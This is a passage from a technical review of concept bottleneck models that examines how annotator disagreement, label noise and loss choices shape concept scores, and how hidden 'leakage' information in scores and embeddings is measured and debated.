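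A majority-trained score can also be too low. Suppose everyone says yes to half of the photographs, 40 percent of people say yes to the other half, and the model cannot tell the halves apart. The average share is still 0.70. A majority vote of five annotators labels all of the first half 1 but only 32 percent of the second half, so the model learns a score of 0.66. There is therefore no general way to convert a majority-trained score back into an annotator share.

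### A probability of "yes" is not a degree

*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes a concept score as the confidence that the concept is observed in the image. This matches the derivation above for yes-or-no labels if "observed" means that an annotator would say yes. The wing's redness affects the score only by changing annotators' answers.

Suppose annotators' thresholds for "red" are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 on a redness scale from 0 to 1. Half of them say yes to a wing with a redness of 0.5, and all of them say yes to wings of 0.65 and 0.95. The ideal scores are 0.5, 1 and 1, so a moderately red wing gets the same score as a scarlet one. But a small increase in redness from 0.45 to 0.55 raises the score from 0.25 to 0.75. A score of 0.5 could also come from a scarlet wing in a photograph so dark that half the annotators miss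 the colour.

The labels, rather than the choice between squared error, (p − t)², and binary cross-entropy, determine whether a concept predictor's score measures a probability or a degree. The average label minimises both losses. With either loss, a model trained on yes-or-no labels therefore learns the probability of a yes, and one trained on redness ratings between 0 and 1 learns the average rating.

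One common adjustment to the loss does change the score, however. Because most bird concepts are absent from most photographs, Koh and colleagues weighted the loss for each concept by the imbalance between its positive and negative labels, which was about 1 to 9 on average. If positive labels count w times as much as negative ones and the average label is m, the score settles at

wm / (wm + 1 − m).

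With w = 9, an average label of 0.7 produces a score of 0.95, and an average label of 0.1 produces a score of 0.5. Someone who read that 0.5 as an even chance would overestimate the probability fivefold. The weighting has little effect on species-level labels if the model recognises the species, because m is then 0 or 1. It matters much more for labels that vary between similar photographs. One can recover the average label by calculating m = p / (p + w(1 − p)), but only if the weight is known.

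### Average grades and ordered levels

For the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues trained the concept predictor by squared error on radiologists' grades. The average grade minimises this loss, so the score measures degree but doesn't show disagreement. If half of all radiologists would grade the narrowing of a joint as 1 and the other half as 3, the ideal score is 2, the same as if they all graded it as 2. Squared error also treats the steps between grades as equal, so moving from grade 0 to 1 counts as much as moving from 2 to 3.

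Koh and colleagues rescaled each concept to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a bone-spur score of 0 means an average grade, not the absence of a spur. Many of the zeros in the original data were also assumed. Apart from joint-space narrowing, radiologists graded the concepts only for participants who had reached a standard threshold for arthritis in at least one knee at some visit, and researchers filled in 0 for everyone else.

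The reported concept errors for the two datasets are hard to compare because they use different measures. For the knees, the root mean squared error was 0.53 standard deviations with independent or sequential training and 0.54 with joint training. For the birds, the models got 3.1 to 3.4 percent of concept labels wrong.

We can roughly compare the two concept predictors by the share of the labels' variance that their predictions don't explain. Always predicting the average grade would give an error of about 1 on the knees, so an error of 0.53 leaves 0.53² = 28 percent of the variance unexplained. If 20.5 percent of the bird labels are 1, as estimated earlier, their variance is 0.205 × 0.795 = 0.163, and an error rate of 0.034 leaves 21 percent unexplained. If only a tenth of them are 1, it leaves 38 percent. By this measure the two predictors do about equally well, even though the bird model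 has the advantage that all birds of a species share the same labels.

REC-CBM, the essay-grading model, predicts a probability for each level of a scale instead of a single average. Zhao and colleagues train it with cross-entropy over the three or five levels, so the ideal output is the share of annotations at each level. This distinguishes an answer whose ratings split between 0 and 4 from one that is always rated 2. But as with the tissue grades described earlier, the loss doesn't depend on the order of the levels. If the label is 3, the loss is the same whether the remaining probability falls on 2 or on 0.

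To use the order of the levels, Zhao and colleagues calculate each answer's expected level, which is the sum of the levels weighted by their probabilities. For every pair of answers with different labels in a training batch, they add the loss ln(1 + e^−d), where d is the expected level of the answer with the higher label minus that of the other. The loss is 0.13 if the answer with the higher label has an expected level of 3 and the other has 1, 0.69 if both have 2, and 2.13 if the 3 and 1 are reversed.

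The ranking loss keeps falling as the gap between two scores widens. For two answers labelled 2 and 3, a gap of 2 gives a lower loss than the correct gap of 1. The loss therefore improves the order of the scores but can stretch the distances between them, so the expected level is no longer exactly the average rating.

With the language model RoBERTa as its text encoder, REC-CBM predicted the exact level for 73.5 percent of concept labels in one set of short answers, compared with 71.5 percent for a standard CBM. Both models reached 76.3 percent on a second set. On essays, which had five levels instead of three, REC-CBM reached 63.8 percent and the standard CBM 58.3 percent. Removing the ranking loss lowered grading accuracy less than removing the part that extracts separate evidence for each concept. Exact-match accuracy is a poor test of an ordinal loss because it treats a prediction one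 level away from the label the same as one four levels away. The labels came from language models, so these figures measure agreement with reviewed machine ratings.

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) trains a second output for each concept, alongside the usual concept score, to predict whether the annotators disagreed. This output learns the probability that at least one annotator differs from the rest. If 70 percent of annotators would mark the concept as present, that probability is 1 − 0.7² − 0.3² = 0.42 for two annotators but 0.83 for five. The output therefore depends on the number of annotators as well as on the picture, and its values are comparable between datasets only if they use the same number of annotators.

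When a dataset does not record disagreement, the same model can learn a variance from the gap between its score and the label. This would be useful for ratings, where an average of 2 can come from either consensus or a wide split. For a yes-or-no label, an average of m already implies a variance of m(1 − m), so an ideal variance output adds no information to an ideal score.

### Soft, sampled and majority labels on CIFAR-10H

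In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (May 2026) compared several of these training schemes on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object, each labelled by about 50 people. The labels name objects, such as "cat" or "dog", rather than concepts. The derivation also applies to concept labels, but the effects may differ in size, because the annotators chose one object out of ten rather than answering separate questions about features or degrees.

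In each run, the researchers trained a network from scratch on 80 percent of the images and tested it on the rest. The soft-label version learned from the distribution of each image's votes. Another version drew one vote at random for each image at the start of every epoch (one pass through the training data). A third, called multipass, cycled through each image's votes, one per epoch. The majority version used each image's most common answer throughout.

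Gheibi and Ghazizadeh prove that soft labels and randomly drawn votes have the same expected loss. Drawing votes adds 1 − Σpₖ² to the average squared length of the gradient, where pₖ is the share of votes for object k. This term is 0.42 for a 70 to 30 split and zero for a unanimous image, so the extra noise is concentrated on images people disagree about.

The table shows the average cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the full distribution of votes on the test images. Lower is better. To simulate smaller panels, the researchers sampled 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per training image from its full distribution.

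| Training labels | 5 votes | 10 votes | 25 votes | 50 votes | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 0.586 | 0.579 | 0.539 | 0.563 | 0.510 |
| One random vote per epoch | 0.560 | 0.549 | 0.517 | 0.529 | 0.505 |
| Cycling through the votes | 0.565 | 0.537 | 0.512 | 0.524 | 0.494 |
| Majority vote | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 0.728 |

With the full distribution, soft labels and random votes performed equally well, as expected from the proof. Majority labels were much worse by this measure but only slightly less accurate. The majority model classified 85.7 percent of the objects correctly, compared with 86.9 percent for soft labels. Its calibration error was 7.0 percent, compared with 1.9 percent for soft labels. These results are consistent with majority voting mostly preserving the winning answer while exaggerating how certain it is.

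With fewer votes, hard labels that changed from epoch to epoch did better than soft labels at every panel size. The evidence is only suggestive, because each setting had five runs and none of the differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It is also unclear why the changing labels did better. They led to flatter minima, where small changes to the network's weights hardly affect the loss. Cycling through votes in a fixed order had the same effect, so randomness alone is unlikely to be the cause.

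Test loss was higher when the labels were redrawn less often. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept each randomly drawn vote for 5, 10 or 50 epochs, the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669 respectively. CUB has only one worker's answer for each photograph, so there is no other vote to draw. In theory, a network may learn the annotator share from single votes, but it can memorise a vote that it sees in every epoch.

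*Distributions In, Distributions Out* compared training on soft labels with training on majority labels, using a harder subset of CIFAR-10H and two collections of text. It reports the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the amount by which a model's cross-entropy exceeds its lowest possible value, and is zero only if the model reproduces the annotators' distribution. Training on soft labels reduced the divergence by 32 percent on the images, 13 percent on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 16 percent on rating politeness. The paper gives 32 percent as the average, but its results average about 20 percent. Accuracy rose from 51.8 to 55.3 percent on the sentence task and did not change significantly on the others. The politeness data had fewer than seven annotators per item, so soft labels can help even with few annotators.

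### What random label errors do to a CBM

Studies of mislabelled concepts usually introduce errors into labels assumed to be correct. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped each binary label in CUB and Animals with Attributes 2 with a fixed probability γ, independently of the others. In their main experiments, they trained the concept predictor and class predictor independently.

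| Labels flipped | CUB concepts correct | CUB species correct | Animal concepts correct | Animal classes correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 78.5% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 78.1% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 75.3% | 41.9% |

Park and colleagues added errors to both the concept labels and the species labels, but errors in the concept labels alone caused almost the same loss of accuracy. On CUB, flipping 10 percent of the labels lowered accuracy by 16.6 points.

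The collapse at 40 percent is surprising because, in theory, random flips at this rate still leave the correct label more likely than the wrong one. If each label flips with probability γ, the average label after flipping is 1 − γ for a concept whose true label is 1, and γ for one whose true label is 0. At 40 percent, a model with unlimited data would learn scores of 0.6 and 0.4, which a threshold of 0.5 still separates. But the model has only about 30 training photographs per species, which is little data for learning such a small difference.

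Independent training adds a second problem because the class predictor learns from zeros and ones but then receives scores closer to 0.5. Sequential training lets it adapt to those scores. With 30 percent of the labels flipped, the sequential model identified 47.0 percent of the species correctly, compared with 23.3 percent for the independent model. With 40 percent flipped, the accuracy of both collapsed. The joint model still identified 50.1 percent of the species, but only 57.3 percent of its concept predictions were right, so its species accuracy is weak evidence that its explanations are true.

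Flipping labels reduced accuracy more for some concepts than for others. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if its accuracy falls by more than the average drop across all concepts, and about 23 percent of the concepts met this definition. With 40 percent of the labels flipped, accuracy was 39.6 percent for susceptible concepts and 98.6 percent for the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the class predictor were all susceptible.

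Park and colleagues suggest that rare concepts are the most susceptible. This is easier to defend than their other suggestion, that susceptible concepts are more ambiguous in meaning, which is doubtful here because the labels were flipped regardless of meaning. If a concept is present in 10 percent of photographs and 40 percent of its labels are flipped, 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 42 percent of the labels are 1, and only one in seven of those is correct. Park and colleagues illustrate susceptibility species by species, and the 23 percent is close to the estimated 20.5 percent of species labels that are 1. The susceptible concepts for a species may therefore be mostly the features it has, which a model trained on the flipped labels tends to miss.

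### Flatter minima and a preference-based loss

Park and colleagues propose sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) as a remedy. At each training step, SAM finds the small change to the network's weights that would raise the loss most, then updates the original weights using the gradient at the changed weights. This favours flat minima, where fitting a few wrong labels exactly should bring less benefit.

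SAM raised the accuracy of susceptible concepts on CUB by about four points at both 20 and 40 percent noise. It raised species accuracy from 74.3 to 79.0 percent with no added errors, from 50.3 to 54.2 percent at 20 percent noise, from 23.3 to 28.5 percent at 30 percent noise, and from 4.0 to 5.0 percent at 40 percent noise. The gain with no added errors was thus nearly as large as the largest gain with them, at 30 percent noise. On the animal dataset, SAM added 1.3 points without errors, 1.5 points at 30 percent noise, and 4.7 points at 40 percent noise. SAM therefore seems to be a generally better way to train these models, with some evidence that it also helps against label errors.

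*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different loss, CPO, which assumes only that the recorded label is preferable to one the model would produce itself. For each concept, the model draws a 0 or a 1 according to its current score. If the draw matches the recorded label, the score stays the same; otherwise, training pushes the score towards the recorded label, just as binary cross-entropy would.

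For a label of 1, the probability of a mismatch is 1 − p, so the average push is (1 − p)² instead of 1 − p. For a label of 0 it is p² instead of p. This changes the score that the model learns from disagreement. If 70 percent of similar photographs carry the label 1, the pushes balance when

0.7(1 − p)² = 0.3p²,

which gives p = 0.60. An average label of 0.9 gives 0.75. If Penaloza and colleagues' formula for the average gradient holds in practice, CPO thus draws scores towards 0.5, and they no longer equal the annotator share even with unlimited data.

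The theoretical case for CPO is weaker than it looks. Penaloza and colleagues prove that label errors change CPO's gradient no more than they change the gradient of binary cross-entropy. But CPO's gradients are smaller in general, and halving binary cross-entropy would also shrink the effect of errors. The relative influence of correct and mistaken labels matters more. At a score of 0.9, a correct label of 1 and a mistaken label of 0 produce gradients of size 0.1 and 0.9 under binary cross-entropy, a ratio of 1 to 9. Under CPO the sizes are 0.01 and 0.81, a ratio of 1 to 81.

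The experiments are more persuasive. Without added errors, CPO raised the species accuracy of a joint CBM on CUB from 75.3 to 80.0 percent. Penaloza and colleagues also tested two more structured kinds of error. In one, the chance of flipping a label depended on how sure the CUB worker had been, from 10 percent for the most certain labels to 40 percent for the least certain. With these errors, replacing binary cross-entropy with CPO raised species accuracy from 73.3 to 79.3 percent and concept AUC from 0.876 to 0.913.

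In the other experiment, they altered labels within groups of related concepts, as when an annotator records a red wing as brown. With errors in 40 percent of the groups, the CBM trained with binary cross-entropy correctly identified 68.2 percent of the species and had a concept AUC of 0.652. The CBM trained with CPO identified 78.0 percent and had a concept AUC of 0.695. CPO mostly preserved species identification, but the concept scores remained poor, since an AUC of 0.5 is chance.

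### How random flips differ from annotator disagreement

Independent flips produce records that no annotator would write. If 20 percent of all labels flip, a species with about 23 of the 112 concepts loses about 5 of them and gains about 18 of the other 89, so half of the features on its new list are false. An annotator who chooses "brown" instead of "red" makes one false positive and one false negative together. Flips within concept groups are closer to this kind of error. Park and colleagues found that they reduced concept accuracy slightly more than independent flips at high error rates, although the overall pattern was similar.

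Flips are also equally likely for every picture. With 20 percent of labels flipped, a scarlet wing and a rust-coloured wing that both started with a label of 1 have the same ideal score of 0.8. Real annotators might call the scarlet wing red 95 percent of the time and the rust-coloured one red 60 percent of the time. A model trained on single votes would learn this difference, which is useful information about the birds and the word "red". A method that suppresses disagreement could remove it. CPO's formula, for example, turns shares of 0.95 and 0.60 into scores of 0.81 and 0.55.

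Linking the flips to workers' certainty makes them only somewhat more realistic. The lowest of CUB's four certainty levels means that the part was not visible, and nothing suggests that a worker's answer about a hidden tail is a 60-40 guess. Some errors also go in only one direction. Penaloza and colleagues point out that randomly cropping images during training can remove a feature while its label stays 1, and cropping never adds an absent feature.

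Consistent errors may harm accuracy less than random ones, because a wrong label that is the same for every photograph of a species still helps to identify that species. They do more harm to the explanation, however. Park and colleagues had ChatGPT label the CUB concepts for each species. Its labels had a similarity of only 21.8 percent to the reference labels. This figure probably measures overlap among the features marked present, since coin flips would match about half of all binary labels. A CBM trained on ChatGPT's labels still reached 68.5 percent accuracy in naming species, compared with 50.3 percent when 20 percent of the labels were flipped at random.

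Workers' own labels may be no easier to learn from than random flips. They differ from CUB's species labels almost as often as labels with 20 percent random flips do. The joint CBM in the CUB audit named only 58.2 percent of the species when trained on workers' labels, while Park and colleagues' joint model named 69.2 percent with 20 percent of its labels flipped. This comparison is rough because the networks and training procedures differ. Some of the workers' labels that differ from the species labels describe real differences in plumage or pose, and a model that learns them loses an easy cue to the species without learning anything false.

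Park and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only binary concepts. The noise experiments in both papers measure success against the labels from before errors were added, and neither paper tests whether a remedy preserves genuine disagreement. The lung nodule ratings described earlier would allow such a test. A researcher could train the same concept predictor separately on one radiologist's ratings, on the average of three radiologists' ratings, and on the majority rating of those three, then compare its scores with a fourth radiologist's ratings, which were left out of training.

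## Unnamed information carried by graded concept scores

A model trained on concept labels of 0 and 1 still outputs scores in between, and small differences between those scores can carry information unrelated to the concept. Suppose "red wing" usually scores 0.62 for one bird species and 0.58 for another. A person would read either score as a wing that is probably red, but the class predictor can learn to use the difference to separate the species. The score then helps identify the species in a way that the words "red wing" do not account for, which is called leakage.

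Soft scores, which reach the class predictor without rounding, can carry information beyond the named concepts even when every training label was hard. Hard scores, which the model first rounds to 0 or 1, can carry less of it.

### A prediction that rounding destroys

Take two invented species, A and B, that are equally common. One worker labels each photograph. In both species, 60 percent of the photographs have a 1 for "red wing" and 60 percent have a 1 for "long tail", in the same combinations. The labels therefore give no clue to the species, and a predictor that could not tell the photographs apart would score both concepts 0.60 every time. A jointly trained model might instead learn these scores:

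| Species | "Red wing" | "Long tail" | Difference | Rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.58 | +0.04 | 1 and 1 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.62 | −0.04 | 1 and 1 |

If the class predictor multiplies the difference by 115 and applies the logistic function, a bird of species A gets a probability of 1/(1 + e^−4.6) = 0.99 of being A, and a bird of species B gets 0.01, so the model classifies every bird correctly. With rounded scores, the difference is always zero and the probability is always 0.5, so the model can't distinguish the species. The explanation is the same in both cases. It lists a red wing and a long tail, and it matches 60 percent of the labels.

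Joint training favors this arrangement because it barely raises the concept loss. Moving the two scores away from 0.60 adds about 0.0017 in total to the average concept loss, while the species loss falls from ln 2 = 0.693 to 0.010. Since λ multiplies the concept loss, the move lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 400. Even then, the model could use 0.601 and 0.599 with a larger multiplier, because the added concept loss shrinks with the square of the shift. In practice, noise and limits on the size of the weights determine how small the shift can be.

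*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives a similar example with cats and dogs, which both have fur and a tail. A model that scores fur slightly above tail for cats, and tail slightly above fur for dogs, can distinguish the two animals by comparing the scores, even though both concepts apply equally to each animal.

### Early experiments

In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues trained models for the knee x-rays with only one concept each. They compared these with an "oracle" that predicted the severity of arthritis from the radiologists' actual grade for the same concept. If a score contained only information about its named concept, no model should do much better than the oracle. Averaged over the ten concepts, the typical error was 0.69 severity levels for the oracle, 0.68 for the independent models, 0.64 for the sequential models and 0.47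 for the joint models. With one concept, the joint model's error was 0.44 and the oracle's was 0.80. Using all ten concepts lowered the joint model's error only to 0.42, so a single score carried nearly everything the model needed. A continuous score might legitimately record finer differences than a radiologist's whole-number grade, but the sequential models could use that advantage too.

The sequential model still has leakage, as Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 with handwritten digits. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) describes and repeats their experiment. The task is to say whether a digit is odd or even, and the only concepts are "is a 3" and "is a 4". Mahinpei and colleagues removed all the 3s and 4s from the data, so both concepts were absent from every image. The model was still right about 69 percent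 of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

No part of the sequential concept predictor's training rewards it for encoding odd and even. Lockhart and colleagues explain the result with groups of points on a plane. In simplified form, four groups lie at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the concept is "above zero". The first and third groups belong to one class and the second and fourth to the other, so the concept is useless for predicting the class. If the predictor's logit is simply the height, the groups score 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88. The predictor has learned the concept correctly, but its scores also preserve each group's distance from the boundary, which is enough to separate the classes. Rounding the scores to 0, 0, 1 and 1 removes the distance.

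Rounding also removes genuine uncertainty about whether a concept is present, and that uncertainty can be useful. Lockhart and colleagues therefore tried repeated dropout, running each input through the concept predictor many times with a random selection of its units switched off each time. One version averages the soft scores. The other rounds each run's score to zero or one before averaging, so the result resembles the share of annotators who marked the concept as present. The table gives the percentage of correct class predictions.

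| Data | Soft scores | Hard scores | Average of soft runs | Average of rounded runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four groups, irrelevant concept | 85.6 | 49.5 | 83.7 | 49.7 |
| Digits without 3s and 4s | 67.3 | 50.5 | 64.9 | 50.2 |
| All digits | 64.2 | 59.6 | 62.7 | 59.8 |
| One class lies on the concept's boundary | 99.7 | 51.9 | 99.3 | 95.2 |

With all the digits present, knowing which images are 3s and 4s determines the answer for a fifth of the images and the rest must be guessed, so the concepts allow an accuracy of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60 percent. Hard scores and rounded runs reach almost exactly that accuracy. Averaging soft runs leaves most of the leakage in place.

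In the last row, doubt about the concept identifies the class, and rounded runs recover nearly all the lost accuracy. They did less well on another set where the doubt was slighter, reaching 59.5 percent against 48.6 for hard scores. Whether the recovered accuracy counts as leakage depends on the definition. Lockhart and colleagues consider it a legitimate use of uncertainty, but the concept's name doesn't indicate how close a case is to the boundary, and a reader who sees 0.5 would have to know that this value indicates one class.

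Havasi and colleagues kept the scores hard and asked why such models are less accurate. One reason is that they predict each concept separately. Suppose an animal has either fur or scales, never both, with equal probability. Separate draws at 50 percent produce "both" a quarter of the time and "neither" another quarter, so half of the lists are impossible. Their autoregressive predictor draws the concepts in sequence, each conditioned on the earlier draws, so it can rule out "scales" after drawing "fur". The model draws many lists and averages the class predictor's outputs. The class predictor learns from true labels, so in the example of species A and B it would predict 50 percent for every list, and a shift from 0.60 to 0.62 would not change the average.

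The second reason is that the concept list may lack information the task requires. Havasi and colleagues therefore add a side-channel, a small set of unnamed binary concepts that the model learns. A user can include them for accuracy or average them out to get a prediction based only on the named concepts. They report that the side-channel made hard CBMs more accurate without harming the concept predictions. They also report that drawing concepts in sequence improved concept accuracy over both soft CBMs and ordinary hard ones.

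### Concept embedding models

The concept embedding model (CEM) gives unnamed information much more room. For each concept, it computes two vectors from the input, one for the concept being present and one for its being absent, and derives a score p from them. The class predictor receives the mixture

p × (vector for "present") + (1 − p) × (vector for "absent").

In the CUB audit by Saralajew and colleagues, each vector has 16 numbers. The class predictor therefore works with 112 × 16 = 1,792 numbers, while a reader sees 112 scores.

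Rounding p does not stop the vectors from carrying unnamed information. If two birds both score exactly 1 for "red wing", the class predictor receives each bird's vector for "present", and the two vectors can differ in all 16 numbers. The concept loss applies only to p, so the vectors may contain anything else that helps with the task.

The vectors in concept embedding models (CEMs) seem to contain a good deal of unnamed information. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) found that a CEM's class accuracy rose with the amount of class information in its vectors and did not follow its concept accuracy. They also cite an earlier result on the CUB bird dataset, in which removing up to 90 percent of the concepts left a CEM's species accuracy almost unchanged. Giving more weight to the concept labels in training reduces leakage in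 an ordinary concept bottleneck model (CBM), at least up to a point. In CEMs, it made each vector more informative about its own concept but also about the other concepts.

### What rounding removes on CUB

To measure leakage, Saralajew and colleagues froze a trained model, fitted a simple linear classifier (a probe) to its concept scores, and recorded how often the probe predicted the correct species. They then rounded the scores and fitted the probe again. The first two rows are for models trained on workers' labels for each photograph, and the last two are for models trained on labels shared by a whole species. All figures are percentages of birds classified correctly, except those in the last column, which are in percentage points.

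| Training labels | Model | Model's own prediction | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Lost by rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | CBM | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | 5.1 |
| Photograph | CEM | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 13.5 |
| Species | CBM | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 0.6 |
| Species | CEM | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 0.1 |

The gap in accuracy between a model and the probe on its scores estimates how much the model relies on information outside the scores. For the CEM, this gap is 15.3 points with photograph labels and 7.2 with species labels. A probe on the CEM's vectors comes within two points of the model's own accuracy in both cases, so the missing information is in the vectors. The CBM's gaps are 1.0 and 3.6 points. An ordinary CBM has no route around its scores, so these gaps probably reflect differences in how the probe and the model's own class predictor learned. A few points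 of the CEM's gap may have the same cause.

With photograph labels, rounding removes substantial information. Similar birds carry different labels here, so many scores should lie well between 0 and 1, where small differences can vary with the species. But the CBM's rounded scores still identify 52.1 percent of the birds, whereas the workers' labels identified at most 37.5 percent. The rounded predictions therefore contain more information about the species than the labels the model was trained to predict. Some of this extra information is harmless, since training averages out individual workers' mistakes. It can also mean that the pattern of zeros and ones has become a code for the species. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, cite Mahinpei and colleagues for the finding that hard concepts leak too, though more weakly.

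With species labels, rounding removes almost no information, because a model that has recognised the species already gives scores near 0 or 1. More importantly, zeros and ones are enough to identify a bird's species. Eight yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2⁸ = 256 species, and CUB has 200 species and 112 concepts, with a different row of labels for each species.

Saralajew and colleagues confirmed this without fitting a classifier. They rounded the CEM's scores for each test photograph and found the species whose 112 labels matched the rounded scores most closely. On average, the closest species' labels differed from the scores in only 3.9 places, and that species was the correct one 70.5 percent of the time. Even hard scores can therefore reflect the species more than the features they are named after.

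The audit also traces some species information to the overall size of the scores. In a standard CBM, a concept's logit is the product of the length of the network's internal vector for the photograph, the length of the concept's weight vector, and the cosine of the angle between them. A longer internal vector makes all the logits more extreme, whatever the bird looks like. When Saralajew and colleagues fixed both lengths at 1, concept accuracy barely changed, from 82.8 to 81.6 percent, but species accuracy fell from 39.8 to 3.4 percent. This drop is weaker evidence of leakage than it appears, because fixing the lengths also limits the logits to between −1 and 1 and the scores to between 0.27 and 0.73, and it prevents one internal vector from pointing towards several quite different concepts.

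### Measuring leakage

A probe depends on the classifier one chooses, and it gives one figure for the whole set of scores. Parisini and colleagues define a measure for each concept, the concepts-task leakage score. If c is the concept's label, ĉ its score and y the class, then

CTL = max(0, I(ĉ, y)/H(y) − I(c, y)/H(y)).

H(y) is the entropy of the class, or its uncertainty in bits. I is the mutual information, or how many bits of that uncertainty knowing the score or the label removes. The measure is 0 if the score is no more informative about the class than the label is, and it cannot exceed 1.

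For two equally common species, H(y) is 1 bit. Suppose "red wing" has the label 1 for 75 percent of the first species and 25 percent of the second. Someone who guesses the species from the label is wrong a quarter of the time, which leaves

−0.25 log₂ 0.25 − 0.75 log₂ 0.75 = 0.81 bits

of uncertainty, so the label provides 0.19 bits. If the species can be read from the score with 10 percent errors, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits and the score provides 0.53. The leakage is 0.53 − 0.19 = 0.34, about a third of all there is to know about the species.

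The calculation assumes that the labels are correct. Suppose that every bird of the first species has a red wing, no bird of the second does, and workers answer wrongly a quarter of the time. The labels would look the same as before. A predictor that detects red wings accurately would identify the species every time, so its score would provide 1 bit of information about the species and its measured leakage would be 0.81, even though the score encodes only whether the wing is red. On data labelled once by untrained workers, high measured leakage may partly reflect a predictor that is more accurate than its labels.

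The measure used by Makonnen and colleagues has the same weakness. It takes all concepts together and asks what the scores add for someone who already knows the true labels:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

To estimate it, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the labels alone and another on both labels and scores, then subtract the second classifier's log loss from the first's. For species A and B, the result should be 1 − 0 = 1 bit, because only the scores distinguish the two species, and they do so perfectly. In the example with the careless workers, it is again 0.81 bits. Makonnen and colleagues tested the method mainly on artificial data, where the estimate generally fell as they reduced the leakage they had built in. With few examples, the estimate was sometimes negative, although the true quantity cannot be.

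Leakage measures are needed because accuracy may not reveal leakage. On a dataset of simple coloured shapes, Parisini and colleagues trained two soft CBMs that differed only in the weight on the concept loss. Both predicted every concept and class correctly. But when the class predictors received the true concept labels instead of the scores, one model still reached the maximum possible accuracy, while the other fell 67 points short of it. The CTL score distinguished the two models. Its correlation with this kind of shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight datasets, and was 0.72 on CUB.

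Parisini and colleagues then used the measures to look for causes of leakage. Raising the weight on the concept loss reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. Leakage was greater when the class predictor received unrestricted logits instead of values between 0 and 1. Where the true relation between concepts and class was not linear, a linear class predictor increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons, because the concept scores had to supply what the class predictor could not compute. Removing concepts that the task required increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

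### Is some leakage acceptable?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defends leakage on the grounds that real concept lists are almost never complete, because experts cannot foresee every feature a task will require and labelling is expensive. If "scales" is missing from a list of animal features, a model confined to the list will struggle to recognise reptiles. A model with an incomplete list must either obtain the missing information some other way or be inaccurate, and few people will use an inaccurate model.

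Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. First, the model's internal representation must contain the information about the class that the labels lack. Second, the representation must be divisible into a part that holds the concept and a remainder, so that changing the concept leaves the remainder intact. To encourage this, he adds a term to the training loss that measures the task error when all concepts have their true values. The remainder can then lower the loss only by supplying something the concepts do not provide.

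Espinosa Zarlenga's main test uses 22 of the 112 CUB concepts. A hybrid CBM with the 22 concept scores and 500 unnamed units identified species with 73.3 percent accuracy, compared with 47.6 percent for an independently trained CBM that had only the concepts. The two predicted the concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939. He also compared the five largest weights in each model's class predictor for each species. On average the two models shared 4.3 of the five, close to the 4.5 shared by two independent CBMs trained from different random starts. Without the additional loss term, the overlap was 2.0. He concludes that the leaky model is no less interpretable by the usual standards, and that critics who say otherwise have not specified a standard that could show them to be wrong.

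The comparison of weights is weak evidence that the model relies mainly on the named concepts. If all activations lie between 0 and 1, five weights of 2 can add at most 10 to a species' total, while 500 weights of 0.1 can add 50. The named concepts could therefore have the five largest weights and still contribute less than the unnamed units combined. Most of the 26-point gain in accuracy presumably comes from the unnamed units, and for the birds that account for that gain, the listed concepts do not explain why the model chose the right species.

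Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, no model can fully explain its predictions, whether or not it leaks. The listed concepts indeed can't fully explain which species a bird is, but they can fully explain a model's prediction. If a CBM uses hard scores and a class predictor trained on true labels, the listed concepts completely determine its answer, even when that answer is wrong. A reader can then see which answer follows from the concepts and that something is missing from the list.

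How much this matters depends on how people use the explanation. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If the model encodes signs of spread in the score for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade also erases that information without knowing it was there. Parisini and colleagues conclude that if the annotated concepts cannot predict the outcome well and no others are available, the task is unsuitable for a concept-based model.

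Saralajew and colleagues take a position between the two. They accept that some leakage can be benign and regard CUB's concept list as incomplete, but they want to know where the additional accuracy comes from before anyone credits it to the concepts. In their tests, blurring the named body part hardly changed a CEM's concept scores, even where it changed the model's species prediction.

The hybrid model and the CEM should therefore be judged separately. In the hybrid model, unnamed information has its own units, as in the side-channel that Havasi and colleagues proposed, so one can report how much those units contribute to a prediction. In the CEM, it is mixed into the vectors named after the concepts. The defence of unnamed information is much stronger for the hybrid model, where it is almost an argument for keeping such information out of the named scores.

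### Adding concepts instead

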